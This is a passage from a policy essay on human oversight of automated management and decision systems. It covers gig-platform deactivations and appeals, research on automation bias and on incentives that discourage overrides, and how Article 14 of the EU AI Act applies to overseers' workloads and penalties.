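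The court also ruled for drivers of Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*, they had asked about the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" that Ola kept on each of them. A high fraud score can influence a later human decision, because the reviewer may read the driver's explanation with suspicion, and a driver who does not know his score cannot respond to it.

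Two Uber drivers, from Britain and Portugal, won a judgment but did not get a prompt explanation. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had failed to provide the information it owed them. By then the penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023). That total corresponds to 146 days. The EU's newer Platform Work Directive gives platform workers separate rights to human review.

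In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million because it found that no human had reviewed some decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers with low ratings and drivers it suspected of fraud, and the regulator found that it had also automatically and permanently closed some low-rated drivers' accounts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

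Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise fares and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. A justified detour or cancellation can produce similar data. In such a case, no one could have prevented the suspension, and a reviewer could only end it. Any delay by the reviewer cost the driver money but had no consequences for her.

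Uber has appealed. It told Sterling that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the violations.

### How many deactivations are reversed

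Reversals on appeal might show how often the original decisions were wrong. The fullest independent figures for US platforms come from Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), which includes a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those workers said the platform had eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate.

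The result is worrying, but it rests on fewer than 20 people. The survey's sample was not random, so the proportion may not hold for other workers, even in Texas. The proportion also isn't the success rate of appeals, because some of the 40 may never have appealed. If 19 were cleared and only 25 had appealed, for example, about three-quarters of the appeals would have succeeded. More than a third said they could not work out how to appeal, so many mistakes may have gone uncorrected.

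Human Rights Watch found that workers appealing a decision generally had to use the app or email call-centre staff who had little authority to overturn it. The problem is the staff's lack of authority more than penalties, and a more generous target for them would not solve it. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025), Lyft responded to the report by defending the flexibility of app-based work, Amazon supplied written clarifications, and the other five companies did not reply.

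Workers can win an appeal and still end up worse off. In November 2020 Favor, a delivery company in Texas, deactivated a worker for failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to show that she had completed it, and Favor restored her account a week later. Favor was her only source of income, and she fell behind on her rent.

Another worker, Sandra C., did not appeal. The grocery delivery company Shipt told her that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month, or under 2%. She decided the course would be less trouble than an appeal and completed it two days later. Shipt then deactivated her for not completing it, and she had to take it twice more before she could work again. Her choice was sensible given what she knew, but it meant the original error would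 never appear in any count of successful appeals.

Other figures suggest a much higher success rate. In Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*, the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents ride-hailing drivers in New York City, says its process reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Uber could not confirm the number and said it might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. The Guild also said that "permanent" deactivations often result from problems such as late vehicle inspections. A driver who gets her account back after having her car inspected may not have been deactivated by mistake. The Guild may also choose strong cases, which would raise its success rate regardless of how often Uber makes mistakes.

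Uber has said that it resolves 99% of appeals within three days. WageIndicator reports this alongside the case of an Uber Eats courier whose appeal took several months, during which he worked overtime elsewhere for 70% of his former income. His case is consistent with Uber's figure, but the 99% includes rejected appeals, and a quick answer may mean that the case was simple or that nobody looked at it for long.

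### Polish employment offices and naviHealth

Two cases from outside gig and warehouse work show more clearly why people with the power to intervene seldom used it. In 2014 Poland's public employment offices began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor entered a jobseeker's answers and personal details into a computer, which calculated the profile that determined what help the jobseeker could receive. People in the third profile could expect very little. The counsellor was allowed to change the profile the computer assigned.

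Counsellors reversed automated decisions in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to a 2019 AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas. He gave three reasons: they had little time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the process was objective. The first two make overriding harder or riskier, while the third is closer to automation bias. Nobody has shown how much each contributed, so the case does not prove that fear of supervisors was the main cause.

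The low figure may also understate how often counsellors disagreed with the software. Counsellors entered the answers themselves, so one who wanted a different profile could have recorded a doubtful answer more favourably to make the software produce it, and the statistics would have shown no override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out in statute which data the system could use, and the government abolished the profiles the following year.

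naviHealth explicitly required case managers to keep their patients' total days in nursing homes within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. UnitedHealth, its parent company, has said that the tool is a guide and does not determine coverage.

A target like this also makes it harder to judge the algorithm's accuracy. If case managers must keep actual stays close to predicted ones, the predictions will look accurate in the company's records even when patients needed more time.

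The complaint in the Lokken lawsuit alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, appeals overturn fewer than two in every thousand denials. Neither the high reversal rate among appeals nor the low rate among all denials shows how accurate the company's decisions are, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and the other denials were not reviewed again. In 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed.

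### Reading an override rate

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 automated decisions and reverses ten of them, all correctly. Her override rate is 1%, about what it was in Poland. At least three different situations could produce it:

| Situation | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions she notices | Decisions she reverses | Wrong decisions left in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
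| She trusts the system too much | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Reversals cost her too much | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

An employer, court or regulator who saw only the 1% reversal rate could not tell these situations apart. This is one reason why the number of reversals alone would not have settled the Uber case. Even a reviewer who contacted every driver and considered every explanation would reverse few decisions if the software was nearly always right.

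An independent audit of the automated decisions a reviewer left in force would help show whether the system was accurate. In a random sample of 110, the auditor would find no mistakes if it was, and about ten if the reviewer had either missed mistakes or noticed them and let them stand. The audit could not distinguish between those last two possibilities, because that would require knowing the reviewer's private judgement of the cases.

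Changes in the reversal rate are just as hard to interpret. If the employer improves the software, reversals should fall because there are fewer mistakes to correct. If it also raises the reviewer's daily target, reversals should fall further because she has less time for each case, and the whole drop would look like a success. A rise could mean that the software got worse, or that the employer gave her enough time to look at the cases properly.

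## Whether metrics cause the failure to override, and when discouraging overrides is justified

People rarely overrule some systems, and penalties are only one possible reason. The claim that metrics stop people from making overrides they ought to make rests on four premises:

1. People sometimes know better than the system.
2. Overriding costs them something.
3. This cost deters some overrides that would have been right.
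4. Removing the cost would improve results.

The last premise can be false even if the early ones are true. For example, if a penalty deters a few good overrides and many bad ones, removing it would make things worse.

### Whether people know better than the system

In Alibaba's warehouses in China, software tells packers which box to use for an order and how to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing and reduced efficiency (*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, 2021). When packers switched boxes, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time (Imdahl, *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, 2023).

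Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure. In an "information deviation", the packer has information the software lacks and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", she can't follow the instruction exactly or would rather not, perhaps because fitting everything into the small box is too fiddly.

The researchers then changed the software without changing the packers' incentives. The new version predicted which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% under the old software, and packed them 4.5% faster on average. So the overrides contained useful information about what people can do in practice, even though overriding slowed the work.

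Amazon looked for similar information in a 2021 contest with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It asked entrants to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their deliveries, not to find the fastest route. According to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022), the aim was to capture drivers' "tacit knowledge", including their sense of what is convenient and safe. Amazon supplied 6,112 routes its drivers had taken in 2018 and rated each one high, medium or low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity.

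*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021), which describes the winning entry, compares 1,107 routes that had a high rating and no failed deliveries with the fastest possible order of the same stops. The drivers' routes took 12.9% longer on average, or about 23 minutes of extra travel. Amazon therefore gave its top rating to many routes that a program minimising travel time would have rejected. This doesn't show that the drivers were right to overrule Amazon's software, because they started from routes Amazon proposed, and the data don't include those proposals.

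Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, are more sceptical of couriers' judgement. They estimated from records of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai that couriers' routes needed on average 91% more travel time than the best possible route (median 54%). Couriers tended to go to the nearest stop next, even when this made the whole route longer, and inexperienced couriers lost the most time.

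But Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul did not know what instructions the couriers had received, and their ideal route minimises only travel time, so a courier who delayed an office delivery until someone was there to receive it would look inefficient. They acknowledge that couriers may know such things, but conclude that the couriers' choices did more harm than good overall.

### Whether the cost changes what people do

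The interviews show that some drivers and couriers expect to lose something by overriding. To find out whether such losses change behaviour, researchers need cases in which the potential loss varies but the decision stays much the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A simple checklist rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. Judges could already hear this rating before June 2011, when a new law began recommending that they release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. The risk calculation did not change, so judges who already used the ratings learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

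Albright compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the law. Some judges had probably ignored the ratings until the law required judges to consider them, so she adjusted for that. She estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these borderline cases.

To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give the court officer a reason over the phone, which could be as short as "flight risk". Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that she had followed the legislature's advice. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model of mistakes made against a recommendation. However, Albright inferred the fear of blame from the judges' decisions rather than measuring it. Some judges may have thought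 they should respect the legislature's wishes.

Elections offer a more direct test because they change how closely the public watches a judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote, and returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. Public scrutiny probably explains this better than the algorithm becoming more convincing for a few weeks. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed, so many of the additional people detained might have caused no trouble if released, though there may also have been too few of them to affect the overall rate.

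Pay can also affect how often people rely on their own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. In their model, she accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ/(γ + β)

Here λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 1p to her, a correct answer earns 6p and a wrong one has no penalty. She will then accept the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right is at least 17 percentage points higher. So even a rational person who knows both probabilities will follow the AI too often.

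Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with help from an AI, within a five-minute limit. One group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p, plus another 3p if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third group also earned 3p, but their bonus for solving an image themselves was 6p and applied only when the AI had low confidence in its answer. Participants in all three groups could earn at most £1.80.

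The targeted bonus made people less likely to follow the AI when their own judgement would have been better, and it improved their results. The flat bonus led some people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it. This is the best evidence that people make fewer justified overrides when they stand to lose by them, because Holstein and colleagues varied the incentive and knew the correct answers. But they paid people to think independently and did not penalise them for disagreeing with the AI. Participants also had only a few pence at stake per picture, far less than a worker who could lose the account that pays their rent.

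The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The experts relied more on the AI when time was short. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. The AI still improved their performance overall.

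Other experiments suggest the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Perhaps some people under pressure stick with their first decision because they have no time to consider the advice. If so, a shorter deadline could increase overrides in some jobs and reduce them in others.

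Higher stakes may not help either. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, larger rewards, or larger penalties for mistakes, should make people rely less on the AI because thinking becomes more worthwhile. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. An employer that punished every mistake more severely, whether or not the worker had followed the software, might therefore make workers defer to it more.

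### Whether more overrides would improve results

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer override a tool that made decisions from data. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced the profitability of those decisions. Merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for mature and declining products. One plausible reason is that software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may have heard what customers want.

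Other researchers have found that many overrides make things worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they did so. Imdahl describes software that handled most orders automatically and left the rest to planners. The planners changed 5.9% of the orders they received, and only 47% of those changes were improvements.

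In an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues randomly blocked some price changes that staff had proposed but that an algorithm expected to perform relatively badly. Blocking them improved results on average. The finding does not apply to all human price changes, because the experiment did not block those that looked more promising.

These studies measure the overrides that people chose to make. Removing a penalty would add overrides that people had been holding back, and those might be better or worse. If the penalty mainly stops people who are unsure of themselves, the existing overrides would be the most confident ones and the added ones would be weaker. If it mainly stops people who have little to gain personally, such as a reviewer who suspects that a stranger has lost his account unfairly, the added overrides could be better than the existing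 ones. The bail and pricing studies can't show which is more common among drivers or reviewers.

Studies that score overrides use narrow measures of success, such as profit, that don't count avoided accidents. Still, anyone who expects more discretion alone to improve results should bear the burden of proof, because the overrides researchers have been able to score have so often been poor.

### The case for penalising deviation

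Employers have good reason to discourage overrides, because workers can make honest mistakes and some use their discretion to avoid work. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study by Arora and colleagues in which delivery drivers recorded deliveries as failed without attempting them, more often when the customer seemed unlikely to complain. A delivery company needs to be able to question such decisions.

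Discretion can also hide discrimination. Marketplace (2019) interviewed Don MacKenzie, a transport researcher who co-wrote a paper on racial discrimination by ride-hailing drivers in Boston. He warned that giving drivers more freedom to refuse trips could harm some groups of passengers, since drivers might turn down trips to certain neighbourhoods. A driver who refuses such a trip may be worried about her safety or prejudiced, and may not be sure which.

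Customers also need reliable service. While Uber was trying to convince California that its drivers were independent, it let them see a passenger's destination before accepting a trip and set their own fares. Uber later said that a third of its drivers in the state were refusing more than 80% of requests, according to Fox Business' *Uber considers ending fare-setting policy for California drivers*. Business Insider reported that drivers chose the most profitable trips, that passengers found it harder to get a ride, and that Uber planned to withdraw both features.

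The figures came from Uber, which had an interest in taking back control. Many of the refusals were probably reasonable from the driver's point of view. One driver told Marketplace that he had taken a passenger 100 miles from Los Angeles to Bakersfield and driven back without a fare. But refusals that are reasonable for each driver can leave passengers stranded, and a platform has to deal with that. It could pay more for trips that drivers dislike, although passengers would then have to cover the extra pay.

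Some workers like having a manager that applies the same rules to everyone. In *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, Enriquez and Anttila (2025) combine their separate interviews with platform workers in the United States and Finland. Both had talked to people who preferred an automated manager to the human managers from their other low-wage jobs. The Americans described unstable schedules, changing expectations and emotional abuse in those jobs. On the platforms, they could set their own hours and spent less effort guessing what a manager wanted.

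Workers may also trust software to divide work fairly. UCLA Anderson Review describes a retail warehouse experiment in which productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers believed an algorithm had set their workload.

The interviews are a reason for caution about giving managers more power to bend the rules, because managers could use it to excuse only their friends' late deliveries. One of the Amazon warehouse workers described earlier suspected that her managers believed her only because they got on well.

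But the interviews support consistent rules more than they support penalties for breaking them. Enriquez and Anttila note that the Americans who felt more in control were those who had not been deactivated. They also describe drivers who had to choose between following the route and avoiding a blocked road, and a courier whose app ignored a steep hill when estimating her cycling time. A clear rule that excuses delays caused by blocked roads would be just as consistent as one that penalises every delay.

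The main objection to a deviation penalty is that it usually ignores the reason for the deviation, so it deters good and bad overrides alike. Whether the penalty helps overall depends on how common each kind of override is and how much good or harm each kind does.

Suppose drivers at a depot make 100 detours a week. Eighty are unjustified and each costs customers $5, while the other 20 avoid real hazards and each saves $15. Together the detours lose $100 a week. A penalty that stops half of each kind cuts the loss to $50, so it is worth having. But if each justified detour saves $30, the detours gain $200 a week, and the same penalty reduces that to $100. The penalty then does harm, even though four out of five detours are unjustified.

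An employer could do better in both cases by excusing detours around real hazards. If drivers still made all 20 justified detours but only half of the others, the depot would gain $100 a week in the first case and $400 in the second, less the cost of checking drivers' reports.

A flat penalty is easiest to defend where good overrides are rare and bring little benefit, the harm from losing them is easy to undo, and checking the reasons for overrides would take more effort than it is worth. A small penalty for using an unnecessarily large box might meet these conditions if packers could still use one when the items didn't fit. A strike for leaving a dangerous road fails them because a single justified detour may prevent a death. An employer should also be slow to discourage its reviewers from reversing dismissals, since a single justified reversal may prevent serious harm.

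Employers can also choose to discourage or block only the overrides that are likely to be bad. Kesavan and Kushwaha's results suggest letting merchants overrule the tool for growing products but limiting their discretion over mature ones. Huelden and colleagues blocked only price changes that an algorithm had marked as weak. Neither approach requires penalising anyone for disagreeing, though a company could misuse either by deciding that its software is nearly always right.

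### When nobody is penalised for overriding

Perhaps people would fail to correct software even if correcting it had no downside for them. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on human oversight with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they repaid money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

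Some of the professionals chose without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Nobody faced a penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Those who saw the discriminatory AI's grades chose women and Italians less often, so human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences.

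This result supports the view that removing penalties is not enough, but the professionals did not approve whatever the AI suggested. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, but they did not single out its discriminatory advice.

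Most participants would also have earned significantly more by always following the AI, including the discriminatory one. Someone who rejected its advice out of fairness would therefore have lost a little money on average, though she may not have known it.

Thirteen of the professionals also took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override. So an employer might need to say clearly that it wants people to disagree with discriminatory advice, and also promise not to punish them for it.

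People follow biased software in some experiments. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Their choices tended to mirror the AI's racial bias. The radiologists described earlier also followed wrong suggestions, even though they had no target to meet.

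A company that removes a penalty should therefore expect different results from different people. A looser target would probably have changed what NaviHealth's case managers did, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such target. They needed a better way to recognise bad advice, including advice that matched their own prejudices.

### The missing study

No study described here varies the penalty for overriding at random and also records whether the overrides were right. Holstein and colleagues came closest, but varied a reward rather than a penalty. Huelden and colleagues randomised whether an override took effect, but not the penalty for proposing one. The studies of judges relied on changes in the law and in public scrutiny rather than random assignment, and the researchers could not see what each judge privately thought.

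A platform or a large employer could run the missing study with the people who review its automated decisions. For randomly chosen teams, it would stop counting the time spent on reversals when measuring reviewers against their targets, while other teams kept the usual rules. All reviewers would use the same software and have the same authority. Each would privately record her own decision before seeing the software's, and managers would never see these records. Independent experts who did not know which team had handled a case would then check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody had reversed.

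The combination of results would help to separate the explanations:

| Main reason for few overrides | Private judgements under the usual rules | Effect of removing the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty deters good overrides | Often right when the software is wrong | More reversals, most of them right |
| The penalty prevents bad overrides | Often wrong when they differ from the software | More reversals, most of them wrong |
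| Automation bias | Often right, until reviewers see the software's decision | Little change |
| The software is accurate | Rarely differ from the software | Little change |

The study would have to be fairly large, because reversals can be rare. If reviewers normally reversed 1% of decisions and removing the penalty doubled that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, since decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other.

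A similar study of drivers or warehouse workers would be harder. Researchers could not easily ask drivers for their private judgement at every junction, and experts would have to decide afterwards whether a road had been dangerous. The company would also have to convince workers that it had removed the penalty. It could publish the exemption in advance and let a union or another outside body check that nobody in the trial lost work over a detour.

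## What Article 14 of the AI Act requires and whether it covers incentives

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include much of the software that manages workers. The main rule, Article 14, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to override it. The article does not mention the consequences they may face for doing so. A company could therefore give its reviewers a working override button but also set a productivity target that keeps them from using it. Whether that would be lawful depends on how courts interpret a few general words, such as "effectively", "authority" and "support".

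### What the provider has to build

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the party that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service. Paragraph 1, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires systems to be designed with suitable interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi point out in *Better together?* (2025) that the Act does not give human autonomy as a purpose of oversight, although much of the earlier literature did. Under the Act, a reviewer's freedom to disagree with the software therefore matters because it can prevent harm. If the software made no mistakes, a reviewer who never overrode it would be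 consistent with the aim.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the software, such as a screen that shows a driver's explanation beside her fraud score. It can also identify measures for the deployer (the party that uses the system) to carry out, such as a second check on every permanent deactivation. In both cases the provider chooses the measures. Corrêa and colleagues object that the deployer then only carries out the provider's choices, although it knows more about the setting where its staff work.

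Paragraph 4 lists five abilities the overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are for someone who reviews automated driver suspensions.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that the software cannot tell a padded trip from a detour around a closed road |
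| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a high fraud score too readily |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or something else |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation" | She can restore a driver's account |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt all automated suspensions if a map error is producing false alarms |

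The reviewer in the earlier example could have all five abilities. She could reverse only 10 of 16 wrong decisions and still meet her target of 80 cases. She can press the button to reverse an eleventh, but she will then miss her target, so it is unclear whether she is able to override the system in that case.

### What the employer has to add

Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). Competence and training help a reviewer recognise a wrong decision, and authority lets her reverse it. The article does not define support, which could mean technical help, a colleague to consult or enough time.

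Deployers must also take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions for use, which must include the oversight measures. The provider could use these instructions to address the pressures that discourage reviewers from overriding the system, for example by stating that reviewers need at least 15 minutes for a disputed suspension and that the employer must not count reversals against them. An employer that ignored these instructions would risk breaching Article 26.

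But providers have little commercial reason to write such instructions. Software that requires more of the reviewers' time costs more to use, and a competitor could sell a similar product without the requirement. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) raises a related difficulty with the draft law, finding it unclear how a system built to save money through autonomous decisions can also meet intensive oversight requirements.

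An employer defending its targets would probably cite Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The deployer can choose how to carry out those measures but must still carry them out. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom brings a duty to define and test the overseers' tasks, because only the deployer knows what role it has given them.

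### Which work software is high-risk

Article 14 applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines partly by their ability to infer from input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not all automated decision-making software meets the definition. A recital of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

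A dispatch program that always offers a job to the nearest free driver would therefore probably fall outside the Act, as would a rule that closes every account rated below 4.5. The same may be true of the tool Amazon used at JFK8 to add up gaps in scanning, since the guidelines for it describe little more than arithmetic. A fixed rule can get a worker fired as easily as a learned model can, and the manager who might cancel its decision faces the same pressures, but Article 14 would not help either of them.

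The boundary is less clear than these cases suggest. In one example on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tutoring platform suspends any tutor whose performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The Commission treats the whole system as high-risk AI, even though the threshold looks like a fixed rule. The draft guidelines also assess linked AI components together, so that a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. A platform that applied a fixed cut-off to an AI-generated fraud score would probably struggle to present the cut-off as separate software.

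The system must also have one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 4, on work, covers recruitment systems and those intended to make decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act covers these systems because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Self-employed platform workers are covered too, as the tutoring example shows.

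Several of the Commission's examples involve systems that penalize workers for declining work. A scheduler that gives workers lower priority after they decline "priority offers" is high-risk. So is a ride-hailing system that sets drivers' pay partly by their acceptance rates. In the ride-hailing example, the Commission adds, human oversight "exists formally", but in practice the algorithm alone determines pay and appeals rarely change the result.

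By contrast, a food delivery app that suggests busy areas to couriers falls outside point 4. Couriers can ignore the suggestions without losing money or future orders, and the platform keeps no record of who does. The suggestions would probably become high-risk if the platform began to offer fewer orders to couriers who ignored them. The penalty for deviating therefore helps determine whether Article 14 applies. When it applies, Article 14 requires the platform to provide human oversight of the system but does not require it to remove the penalty.

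Employers cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision. The AI Act does exempt some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as compiling attendance records that employees entered themselves. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and software that scores individual workers usually profiles them.

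### Who the overseer is

The five abilities in Article 14(4) are for the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and under Article 26 the deployer assigns that role. A driver who leaves the app's route does not normally have it. Her detour is an override in the ordinary sense, but Article 14 neither entitles her to make it nor protects her from a penalty for it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between people who do a task with an AI system and those who monitor the task and intervene. It states that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must designate and train people for it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a patient who uses a mental health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of danger. The patient is a user, and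 a driver following the app is in much the same position.

She still benefits if oversight works, because it is meant partly to protect her health, safety and rights. Deployers must also inform people that a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing one at the workplace. But neither duty requires them to tell her how likely a strike is, which she would want to know when she sees the road.

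A company could make a worker an overseer, for example by giving an experienced picker the job of pausing a robot system when its instructions become unsafe. The company would then have to give her the authority and support that Article 26 requires. More often, the overseer will be a dispatcher, a shift manager or a member of a risk team. The overseer might act before or after a decision takes effect. According to Griesel and Matschak, a 2020 Commission policy paper listed both prior approval and later review as possible forms of oversight.

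Interviews with drivers and couriers therefore cannot show that Article 14 fails, because it does not entitle them to a usable override. Evidence about people whose job was to check the software is more relevant, although their roles did not closely match that of an Article 14 overseer. NaviHealth's case managers could only request a longer stay, and the Polish counsellors worked with an older profiling system. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, European professionals made hiring and lending decisions similar to high-risk uses under the Act, but they faced no penalty for disagreeing.

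The evidence from gig work is still useful for designing oversight because it identifies some of the harms an overseer should look for, such as a scoring rule that keeps drivers on dangerous streets, and shows why she may miss them. A courier who stays on a bad route to avoid complaints produces a perfect compliance record, so an overseer who checks only exceptions will never see the case. To find such cases, she would have to ask couriers about routes they followed against their better judgement.

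### Reading the Act to cover incentives

A broad reading of Article 14 would naturally start with the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If a target leads a reviewer to let 6 of 16 wrong suspensions stand, oversight has failed to prevent harm that she had noticed. The phrase "in any particular situation" in paragraph 4(d) also supports this reading, because a reviewer whose target leaves room for only ten reversals a day lacks the ability to override whenever she should.

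"Authority" can also be read broadly. An employee who is formally allowed to reverse decisions, but whose employer disciplines her each time she does, has little authority in the ordinary sense of the word. Article 26(2) lists "support" alongside competence, training and authority, so it must add something to those three, and time to do the work is an obvious candidate.

The provider's duties also extend to the workplace. Oversight measures must suit the context of use, and that context differs between an office where each reviewer handles 80 cases a day and one where each handles 10. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks continuously. Corrêa and colleagues explain that, as part of this, providers must consider the context of use and the expertise they can expect of the deployer.

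Providers would find it hard to argue that heavy caseloads are unforeseeable. In an example about employment agencies, the European Commission notes that caseworkers may rely heavily on an AI system "to manage large volumes of applications". The Commission was explaining why the system is high-risk, not interpreting Article 14, but the example would have warned a provider selling such a system that workload affects how people use it.

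A software vendor could reasonably say in its defence that it does not set its customers' targets. A platform that develops its own system cannot, because it is both provider and deployer. It designs the fraud score, employs the reviewers and decides how many cases they must close.

### Reading the Act to leave incentives out

The first argument for reading Article 14 narrowly is its wording. The article names only one reason why a person might wrongly accept an output, automation bias, which is a problem of judgement. It does not mention workload, targets, staffing or reprisals.

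Article 14(5) generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, expressly protects overseers from dismissal and discipline. Because the legislators were specific in these cases, a court might infer that they deliberately left such protection for overseers out of the AI Act.

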